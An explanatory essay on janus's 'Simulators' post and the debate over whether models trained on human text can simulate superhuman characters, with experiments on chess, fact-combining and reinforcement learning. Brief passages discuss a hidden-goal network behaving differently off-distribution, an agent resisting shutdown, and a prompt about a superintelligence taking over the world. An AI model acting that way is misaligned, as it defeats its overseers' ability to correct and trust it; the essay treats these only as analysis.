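# Janus's "Simulators" and whether language models can simulate superhuman characters

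## What the "Simulators" post says

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted "Simulators", a long essay about language models, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. janus claims that a model trained to predict text has no goals of its own and is a simulator, which can produce many different characters, some with goals and some without. The essay bears on whether a model that learned from human writing can produce a character more capable than the people whose writing it learned from, which people still argue about.

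### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on this task, next-token prediction, needs no human graders, because the text supplies its own answers. janus takes the sentence "The answer is a question". The model gets "The" and has to predict "answer", then gets "The answer" and has to predict "is", and so on to the end. Each time, it incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average penalty over N tokens:

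L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower L.

janus leans on one property of this loss. Suppose that after some phrase people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" probability q can expect a penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. So the model does best by matching the real frequencies, and statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Putting everything on tea would be ruinous the first time somebody wrote coffee.

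To generate text with a predictor, one draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this sampling loop a few thousand times produces pages of prose. *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page of Janus's forum comments, includes the remark "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" Next-token training doesn't use this loop. In training, the next token is always the one the human author wrote, whatever the model predicted.

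janus was writing about base models, above all OpenAI's GPT-3, about three months before ChatGPT came out. A base model has had no training as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or add five more questions, or carry on with a story in which somebody asks one. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus Simulators*, warns that the essay won't make much sense to people who know only ChatGPT, and retells an anecdote from it. A user put a question to the model and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one. The first prompt called for the rest of a text with a question in it. The second called for the rest of a text with a very smart AI in it.

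### Why the older categories don't fit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on four kinds of advanced AI, called "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools". Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, cites this chapter and agrees with janus that language models are none of the four.

Safety researchers mostly thought of AI systems as agents, which choose their actions to achieve some goal. GPT-3 can write a smuggler who plans a route and bribes the guards, but it will just as readily write the guards in the same scene and let the smuggler fail because the story calls for it. No single goal explains all of this. In reinforcement learning, the trained network and the agent are usually the same thing, and janus complains that people applied this assumption to GPT without noticing.

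"Simulators" argues that GPT is not well described as an oracle, a genie or a tool. An oracle answers questions truthfully, but next-token prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so the right prediction is a falsehood wherever a person would have written one. A genie carries out commands, but a base model just continues the text, and in human writing obedience is only one of the things that can follow a command. A tool does a specific job, as Google Maps finds routes, but nobody trained GPT-3 for any of the particular jobs people gave it.

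Behaviour cloning comes closest. The term means learning a skill by copying records of somebody exercising it, and it brings to mind a single demonstrator. GPT-3 learned from a multitude of them, and most of the prompts people type describe situations that occur nowhere in its training text. Words combine into new meanings, so a model that has learned how they combine can continue a description of a room and a person that never existed. (janus also holds that a dataset can teach more than its best demonstrator shows, which is a dispute of its own.)

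### The law and the test-taker

To see whether "simulator" was a good name, janus gave GPT a list of definitions of the older categories and let it define the new one. GPT defined a simulator as a system "optimized to generate realistic models of a system", with no objective except realism, that might generate agents or oracles in the process. janus accepted this definition and added that a simulation unfolds over time, in steps. For a language model, each step is one token.

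Anything that appears in the unfolding text is a simulacrum, whether it is a character, a conversation between several characters, or something without a mind, such as a storm. janus explains the difference between simulator and simulacrum by comparing the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but whether the student passes depends on how well that student knows the course. Another student, under the same laws, may do better. Similarly, when GPT-3 gets a question wrong, the failure is primarily that of the character the prompt produced, and a different prompt might produce a character who gets it right.

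A benchmark score measures how one simulated test-taker did, and janus lists cases in which changing only the prompt made a large difference. GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt looked like Python code, and reordering the worked examples in a prompt raised accuracy on benchmarks by up to 30%. Because there are so many possible prompts, janus thinks it unlikely that anyone has found the best test-taker for any test.

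As janus admits, the analogy is loose in places. Physics operates on the complete state of the world, while a prompt gives the model only partial evidence, from which it has to infer the rest. janus also warns that knowledge is divided differently between the law and the things it governs in physics and in language models, but leaves the explanation for a later post. A real student carries the course material in their own head, while most of what a simulated student can recall comes from the network's weights, which every other character also uses. A better prompt can draw on knowledge already in the weights, but any knowledge that training didn't put there has to be in the prompt itself.

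### Any goal, any skill, up to a limit

janus's most general claim is the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction, it runs, "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives". Those agents can be good or bad at reaching their objectives to any degree, "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

The name comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. janus adds the premise that agents are, in principle, predictable. The new thesis follows, because a good enough predictor could then predict what any possible agent would do, and so could simulate it. There is no lower bound on the simulated agent's skill, because a strong predictor must also predict the many fools in its training text. The upper bound is set by the power of the model, not by the skill of the people in the data. So the thesis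 allows for a superhuman character, one that performs a task better than anyone whose text the model learned from, but it doesn't establish that training on human text will ever give a model the power to play one.

In a footnote and in the opening summary, janus adds the condition that the model must be "inner-aligned", meaning that it really does what its training objective rewards. Training tests only a network's predictions on the training text, so a network could in principle score well there while computing something else, perhaps pursuing its own aim that good prediction happened to serve, and then behave quite differently on new text. janus lists this among the open problems and says that prediction orthogonality may fail if it occurs.

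Safety researchers had long argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, an idea called instrumental convergence. "Simulators" considers whether this applies to GPT. The writer Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that one might as well call physics an agent that cares only about obeying the laws of physics, and that Gwern's description leads to dubious predictions. If GPT were an agent that valued correct prediction, it would try to make text more predictable, for instance by steering conversations somewhere dull, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

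janus sees no reason to expect this of GPT, because of how the training works. The loss compares each prediction with a token that a human has already written. The prediction doesn't change what comes next, so during training it has no consequences in the text for the loss to reward or punish. Power is useful only to something that gains by the results of its actions, and nothing in this procedure selects for that. janus contrasts a different kind of model, the generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns by fooling a second network that judges its output. One such generator of anime portraits always posed its characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and this generator could choose what to draw. A text predictor in training gets no such choice, since the hard passages arrive regardless.

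Training shapes the model's internal computation at each token to be useful for later predictions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, therefore objected to calling the objective short-sighted. janus agrees that this happens, but distinguishes internal activations, which affect the loss on later tokens, from the predicted token, which affects only its own loss. janus also concedes that incentives in training don't strictly constrain what a network ends up computing. These properties of training don't restrain the characters the model simulates, so a simulated tyrant may want power as badly as a real one.

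### The argument over the word

The essay was widely read. In December 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed it third by votes among the 339 posts that users had nominated for the forum's annual review. During the review, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the essay's core thesis was wrong and that many readers had confidently drawn false conclusions from it.

Habryka takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule repeatedly until it reaches the time in question. Habryka doubts that GPT makes its predictions this way. For example, a page might show a hash followed by the text behind it. (A hash function scrambles a text into a short string. It is easy to compute and, by design, practically impossible to reverse.) The person who made the page had the text first, hashed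 it, and pasted the two in the opposite order. Simulating that person from the hash onwards doesn't help, because the simulation would need the text they started with. Predicting the answer to a more ordinary problem, such as arithmetic or a hard geography question, requires solving it, and Habryka expects that much of what goes on inside GPT is this kind of problem-solving. Actors do something similar when they read up on the period, or work out a solution with their own knowledge and then fit it to the character.

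The defenders mostly agreed with Habryka about what happens inside the model and denied that janus had said anything different. The researcher Charlie Steiner took "GPT is a simulator" to mean that the text is the world and the network supplies the rule by which the text grows. He thought it was a mistake to read it as saying that the network holds a picture of the physical world and runs it forward. Joe Collman, another commenter, said that a long string of generated text is a simulation and adding one token is a step of it, but that whatever the network does to choose that token is very unlikely to be a simulation. Davis also accepted that models "probably don't work by time-stepping forward a simulation" and that janus might have picked a better word, but thought the point still held. On this account, training is curve-fitting that adjusts a function to lower −log P on the whole internet,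 and it is surprising that this copies a good deal of intelligence out of the data.

Habryka answered that a claim this weak no longer helps anyone predict what a model will do. By that standard, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might be a simulator too, since it also steps a game forward move by move. Steiner replied that AlphaZero, shown the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen. It plays to win, whereas a text predictor continues in the manner of the text it is given, which is a real difference in behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, turned the idea into a forecasting rule that a base model will continue a text as the real process that most probably produced it would. Shah called the rule false if taken literally but good as a first approximation. Habryka objected that current models know more than any living person, so no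 such process exists for some of their output. Shah answered that the rule was meant only for base models.

Steiner and Collman seem to have the stronger case about what janus committed to, since the essay explicitly says that the category ignores implementation. Still, its wording gave readers some excuse for thinking otherwise. One reader counted 47 uses of the word "physics", and janus writes that training pushes models to "reverse-engineer" the physics of their data. Habryka reports that some readers went on to predict that models could never beat people at various tasks because they were only simulating people. Models have since beaten people at some of those tasks. The essay never says that models have this limit, and its upper bound suggests the opposite.

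However, one claim about the model's internals remains. Collman worried that "GPT is a simulator" suggests the model will keep behaving like one, and preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations". This is the inner-alignment condition again. Ordinary prompts can't show which description is right, because both predict the same behavior there. Their predictions could differ on prompts unlike anything in the training text, such as a prompt that asks for a mind better than any human author's.

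Other critics had a different complaint. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that nobody had disagreed with "Simulators", and a commenter replied that Habryka, Turner, Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt had. Turner thinks that talk of simulation often gives "a false sense of understanding". For example, saying that GPT-4 wrote something because it was simulating somebody who would write it doesn't explain how the network works. Turner still credits janus with showing how wrong the earlier speculation about oracles and agents was.

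janus claims less for the essay than either camp does. In a review of it, janus writes that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that people who find controversial claims there have mostly misread it. What it added, in janus's view, was to point these things out to people who hadn't noticed them, and to provide words for people who had noticed and couldn't put it clearly.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had worked with GPT models for years, was one of those people. Their first reaction was "well, yeah, duh", but they later found the name useful. Before it, they had needed a fresh argument each time somebody described GPT as a maximiser of something, or treated a single answer as the full extent of its ability. Now they could reply in every case that the person wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator. Nostalgebraist was puzzled that people agreed with this and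 then went on as before. They kept confusing three things: all the characters a model can simulate, its response to one prompt, and the behaviour that a scoring model rewards in later training.

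## The arguments over whether a character can surpass the authors

janus's prediction orthogonality thesis limits a simulated character's skill only by the power of the model, and leaves open how much power a model can get from human writing. Many people's first guess is that it can't get more than the writers had, because nobody can write down what they don't know.

The predictor might become better than any person at working out what comes next, but users interact with the characters it generates, and a very capable predictor can generate a very ordinary character. So an argument that the predictor can surpass the authors doesn't show that any character will.

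### What text records

janus holds that the best single example in a dataset doesn't limit what a model can learn from it. People worked out the laws of physics from a limited number of observations, and those laws also cover events that nobody has observed. In the same way, a model that had worked out the rules by which text unfolds could apply them to situations no author ever described. janus concedes that this knowledge may be hard to extract, and that several sets of rules may fit the training text equally well and disagree about anything outside it.

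The example janus gives is weak. The Decision Transformer is a model that learns from recordings of actions and their results, then generates actions to match a requested result. According to janus, it equalled the best methods of its kind after training on random actions. A commenter replied that the original paper used random data only for a toy problem. In the commenter's own tests on simulated robots, training on random data gave 4% of the performance of training on expert data.

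Chess provides a better argument that a character can surpass the people who wrote the training text. The 2022 LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that what people typed on the internet also depended on the rest of the world. It rejects the argument that nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet and a model can predict the internet without knowing it. Web pages contain many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. To predict the next move in those games as well as possible, a model would have to play like Stockfish. One could then use it as a chess engine by telling it that two Stockfish engines are playing, giving it the moves so far, and making whatever move it predicts.

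The post claims only that training on text typed by humans doesn't rule this out. It doesn't claim that any model will learn it, since the network may be unable to. Commenters added two other kinds of text that people can write but not reliably predict, records of share prices and the results sections of scientific papers (if people could predict these, they wouldn't have needed the experiments). One commenter objected that, in practice, training on a good collection of chess moves didn't produce even human-level play without reinforcement learning or something like it.

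### Predicting a person and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the page sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section records what happened, while the model has to predict it.

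Yudkowsky argues that an actress playing someone who makes mistakes has to work out which mistake comes next, while the person she plays just makes it. Predicting those mistakes correctly doesn't make her equally error-prone. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, accepted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can require more than human intelligence, but he thought the comparison with being human was wrong. He argued that brains also predict what their senses will report next, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as general and difficult as GPT's. As an example, he mentioned a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which takes a brain that can predict the combined results of a huge number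 of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

Brains and networks both have limited resources, so each has to put its computation where it reduces error most. Kulveit expects that predicting a person's random slips would rarely justify the computation. For systematic errors, the method that takes the least computation is often to go through the same reasoning that produced them, which is closer to imitation than Yudkowsky allows. Another commenter described a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a network that learns to win a third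 of its games has done no better than random play.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he meant text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and that he wasn't comparing the total difficulty of two tasks. He endorsed a reading along these lines. This is enough to refute the view that human-written data must stop a model at human level. One commenter had heard that view from skilled engineers at Google, who gave it up when they heard the example of a hash followed by its original text. But the argument doesn't establish how far a real network will get, which depends on its size, design and data.

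Another commenter asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting people. For example, a model could forecast how a news story will end by predicting the ending directly, or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The commenter expected each method to be better in some respects, and thought that copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work. A model might therefore predict text better than anyone and still do its most useful work by reasoning like a person.

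### How an imitator could win

Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways in which a model that imitates people could do better than they do. The simplest is to remove noise. If two people guess that a 100-kilo crate weighs 80 and 130 kilos, they are off by 20 and 30, but the average of their guesses is off by only 5. A model that gives the average answer beats its typical author. (It has to give the average, though. A model that draws its answers at the frequencies people used will reproduce their errors too.)

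Specialisation also helps a character surpass any one author. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will write about water like a hydrologist and about insects like an entomologist, though no one person is both. It will also write about astrology like an astrologer, because it repeats what people who write about a subject usually say, whether or not it is true.

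The third way, interpolation, is more interesting because it can produce answers that none of the authors had. Cunningham shows this with a small linear model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Anna has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x − y + z = 4. She can work out that y = 2, but she knows only the sum of x and z. Ben has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x + y − z = 6. He can work out that z = 1, but he knows only the sum of x and y. Neither can work out x − y − z. A model that learned from both can calculate that x = 5, and therefore that x − y − z = 2.

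Cunningham's other two ways are better assumptions and tacit knowledge. A model might apply different assumptions to the same data and find, for example, a cycle in astronomical records that every astronomer had missed. Tacit knowledge is involved when people can recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, as is often the case. A model that had learned their judgments could search for the text they would rate highest, although training a model on ratings is not pure imitation.

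How impressive any of this is depends on whom the model beats. Cunningham separates four standards: the average person, the average of everybody's answers, the best single person, and, for each question, whoever answers that question best. He thinks a model can easily meet the first three through less noise and more specialisation, but could meet the last only through interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge. The last standard is the one that matters for an unsolved problem, because no author has the answer. In 2023 he found little evidence that models had met it. He also points out that if people write a lot about things they don't understand, a model that imitates them blends their guesses with the experts' answers and does worse than the experts.

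In the March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disagreed. He said that if the network is good enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that to predict people well, the network must have learned how their thoughts, feelings and ideas produce what they write, and that it could then work out how someone with far greater mental ability would behave. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

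When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, Sutskever described the prediction stage as capturing "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and called this fundamental. He didn't take back his earlier claim, but it is hard to reconcile with this one, because a model would have to generalise very well to describe the behaviour of a person wiser than anyone in the data.

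### When the accurate prediction is ordinary

An accurate prediction of a page that an ordinary person would write is ordinary writing. A commenter on "Simulators" applied this to a prompt that tells a model it is a superintelligence and asks how it would take over the world. The commenter argued that the model would write what a person pretending to be a superintelligence would write, even if it could do better.

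Charlie Steiner made a similar point before GPT-3 existed. He wrote that a model trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would reproduce what people have said about curing it. He thought such a model lacked search, by which he meant working through many logical steps and narrowing down the possibilities until something fits.

janus agreed that this was an important crux, but thought that a model like GPT could in principle solve problems at least as hard as people can. Networks probably do some search internally already, and would do more as they grew. A model that had read all of medicine and much else might also form better concepts than people have, so that a cure was one intuitive step away for the model and many steps and experiments away for us. janus suspects that human knowledge implies many discoveries that nobody has yet drawn from it, but doesn't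 know whether a cure for Alzheimer's is among them. Besides, a model can search in writing, by generating a long chain of reasoning. If ordinary text doesn't show reasoning in enough detail to learn from, people can record or construct text that does. janus added that all this might prove too difficult to compete with other methods.

Steiner admitted that he had badly underestimated how useful simulated human reasoning would be. He then used janus's distinction between the model and its characters to argue against the idea that better concepts are hidden in the network. If the characters hold the knowledge, he argued, someone has to specify a character who knows the cure before the model can write it down. He also doubted that such a character would be safe by default, since anything that finds a cure quickly must be reasoning in inhuman ways. Another commenter said that a simulated researcher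 would need to run real experiments, just as a human researcher would need a laboratory.

The wording of a prompt can still matter a great deal. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned to predict the planets' positions better than astronomers can. It should answer "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" as an astronomer would, mistakes included, but complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" with the planet's real position.

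### Asking for a proof

A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* proposed the prompt "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". Nobody had then proved the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The commenter thought a model could conceivably continue with a valid proof, even one beyond the ability of every author in its data, if such a proof might plausibly appear on the internet some day.

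But cranks write this sentence too. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 texts that open this way contain a false proof. A calibrated predictor, one that matches the real frequencies, will on average write a valid proof at most once in 1,000 samples, even if it could find one every time.

Further evidence in the prompt changes the odds that the proof is valid, which start at 1 to 999. Suppose the prompt also includes a log from a proof-checking program that accepted the proof, and that such a log appears in half of the texts with valid proofs and in 1 in 2,000 of the texts with false ones. The log is then 1,000 times as common among texts with valid proofs, so the odds rise to 1,000 to 999, or about even. Another detail that is ten times as common among valid proofs, and independent of the log, raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%.

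The chance of getting a valid proof is a product of two numbers:

P(valid proof) = P(the text is of the kind that contains one) × P(the model can write one)

The evidence in the prompt raises only the first number. If the model can write a valid proof in 60% of the cases that call for one, the evidence raises the chance of getting one from 0.06% to about 55%. If the model can't find a proof at all, the second number is zero and so is the product. The better prompt then produces only a more convincing false proof, unless it also supplies some of the missing mathematics.

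A poor prompt may not matter much when a computer can check the answers. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a valid proof, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a checking program can find it. When no program can check the answers, as with the question of how to run a country wisely, the good answer would go unnoticed among the ordinary ones.

A commenter on "Simulators" suggested labeling each training text with its true date, its author and whether it is a scientific publication, which would give the model evidence that cranks can't fake. One could then ask for a scientific paper dated 2040. Nearly all text that mentions a publication from 2040 is science fiction, so a model trained without the labels would write more science fiction. The labels would make it extrapolate from real science instead. This too affects the first number, and the model would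 still have to be capable of the science.

### Knowledge that no single author has

When Habryka objected that current models know more than any living person, Shah also replied that it is hard to get a base model to combine pieces of knowledge that no single author would usually combine. Shah's example was a rap about the benefits of blood donation that also reasons soundly about the evidence. Few people write both good raps and careful assessments of medical evidence, so a text that starts as one seldom turns into the other. Shah said that a prompt often works if it makes the text look like the work of a rare author who can do both.

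Habryka doubted that one could say much about base models that didn't also apply to their successors, because the great majority of the data that shaped a current model's thinking comes from the prediction stage. Habryka and Shah can both be right, since the network may contain both the medical knowledge and the ability to rhyme, while most of the characters it generates use only one. Steiner warned that if a character is clever in ways that people aren't, its text will probably stop resembling human text in other ways too.

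### Three points of disagreement

People who disagree about superhuman characters may actually disagree about whether learning to predict text teaches a model superhuman skill. Yudkowsky argues that the prediction objective would reward such skill, and Kulveit argues that a network with limited resources may never acquire it.

Others accept that the network could have the skill but disagree about whether a prompt can elicit it. In 2023, Sutskever expected that simply asking would more or less work. Shah's experience with base models suggests that the prompt must first make the superhuman author believable, which gets harder the less that author resembles anyone who has ever written.

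The remaining disagreement is about whether later training creates the skill. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the data for prediction would run out, and that companies by then reportedly used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for prediction. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, without becoming much better at anything else. If reinforcement learning builds such skills from scratch, little of them comes from the people who wrote the training text. But reinforcement learning may only teach a model to do reliably what it could already do once in 1,000 tries. In that case, the skill came from predicting human text.

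## What experiments show about exceeding the training data

Chess is a good test of whether a model can outplay the people it learned from, because players have ratings and researchers can leave strong players' games out of the training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three small models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

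The models learned only to predict the next character in written records of chess moves, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

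The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. Near 0, it picks the most likely token almost every time. The models outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, and they reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

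### How averaging removes mistakes

Suppose every player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise plays one of ten bad moves, each 4% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each bad move 0.04. Sampling from the model produces the best move 60% of the time, as often as the players find it. Always choosing the model's most likely move produces the best move every time, because each bad move is less likely than the best one.

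Zhang and colleagues prove that plain sampling can't beat the best player, even with unlimited data, if every player is equally likely to have made any given move. A model that perfectly matches the data from k players is then equivalent to picking one of them at random for each move. Its expected score is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (1/k) × Σ R(playerᵢ)

Taking the likeliest move amounts to holding a vote, and a vote can produce better choices overall than any single voter would make. This differs from averaging, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it.

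In the chess experiment, much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the model capped at 1000 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways.

Voting doesn't help when the players all make the same mistakes. Suppose they still find the best move 60% of the time, but only because everyone finds it in 60% of positions and everyone falls for the same trap in the other 40%. The most likely move is then right in 60% of positions, so the model plays no better than the players. Voting can even make the model worse. If 55% of players fall for a trap and 45% find the best move, sampling finds the best move 45% of the time and voting never does.

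Something like this may explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They found less variety in the moves of the 1500 data, although they could measure this only in positions that many games shared. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. Averaging out random mistakes is the simplest of Cunningham's five ways for an imitator to beat the people it imitates, and it can't produce a move that all the players overlook.

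### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, replaced the chess players with simulated experts to control exactly what each one knew. They made up many facts about fictional people and places, and gave each expert some true facts and some false ones. They then generated paragraphs stating what each expert believed, trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs, and asked it to complete the facts.

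In one test, each expert got only 20% of the facts right and was wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got over 80% right at a temperature of 0, but did about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model can therefore be right when most experts are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

In another test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and tended to write about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to 100%, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. The proof about sampling assumes that every author writes equally about everything, which isn't true of specialists. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 10% of those in the other's, so that each scores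 50% overall. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, plain sampling gives the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they write equally about both fields, the probability is 0.5.

The hardest test required answers that no expert knew, which Cunningham calls interpolation. One expert might know that Mira was born in Tavo, and another that the mayor of Tavo is Oren, but neither can name the mayor of Mira's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that some expert did know. It got 34% of the unseen combinations right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names occur together. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them.

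Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step ("Mira was born in Tavo") before answering raised it to over 60%. The second result supports janus's suggestion that a model can work out in writing what it can't produce in one go. But the model had 80,000 examples of how to combine two facts, and Abreu and colleagues don't claim to cover discovering a skill that none of the experts has.

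### Better predictors than people

People are bad at the task that language models train on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

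Some of the gap may arise because many tokens are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second test, 54 people judged how likely one token was compared with another. The models won again, probably in part because people struggle to give calibrated probabilities. According to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), models may also have won because they store more general knowledge than people, and a model that predicts tokens well may still plan poorly.

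Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherently than GPT-2, even though small models predict text better than people do. Writing requires only one good continuation, but predicting text requires assigning a probability to every continuation that somebody might have written.

### Asking for a more skilled character

A prompt can hide skill that a network has. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on chess games and found that it kept an internal estimate of the players' skill. The model played much worse in games that began with random moves, perhaps because it estimated that the players were bad. Karvonen calculated the difference in the network's internal activity between strong and weak players' games, then added this difference to the activity while the model played. Its win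 rate rose by up to 2.6 times. This recovered skill the model had already learned, but didn't take it beyond the strong players in its data.

Telling an assistant that it is an expert does much less. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on hard multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law, with and without a persona in the prompt. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, and personas such as a toddler generally lowered it. One explanation is that post-training has already taught an assistant to answer as well as it can, so telling it to be a physicist adds little. A base model doesn't do this by default, which is why the prompt about a super-smart AI in the anecdote could work on GPT-3.

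Neither experiment tested requests for more skill than the training data contained. Users of the Decision Transformer can make such requests because they specify the result they want. But the model performed poorly after training on random data, which suggests that asking for a high score can't produce good play that the model never learned.

Sutskever's claim that a model could work out how a person wiser than any in its data would behave needs a different test. One could label chess games with the players' ratings, train a model only on games between players rated 1500 or below, and ask it to continue a game labeled as being between players rated 2500. To play at that level, the model would have to learn how moves improve as ratings rise and extend the trend. Lowering the temperature would make the result harder to interpret, because that alone made two of Zhang and colleagues' models play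 better than the players they were trained on.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without showing it any new human solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on problems whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded one version, R1-Zero, for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

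This doesn't settle whether the training created the skill or made an existing one reliable. One way to find out is to give the base model more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 200 attempts, the base model has a 98% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one of the two.

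*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. A base model might sometimes reach a correct answer by luck, especially on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers therefore read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and for most of the problems they checked, at least one attempt used sound reasoning.

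Longer training may change this. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning can create a skill, but the starting model may still have had a small chance of success on those tasks. It was also not a pure base model, since it had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

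Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how much training could teach a model by adjusting only a small, randomly chosen set of its parameters. Adjusting 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that came from adjusting all of them, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is too little space for much mathematics, so most of what the model needed must have been in the network already.

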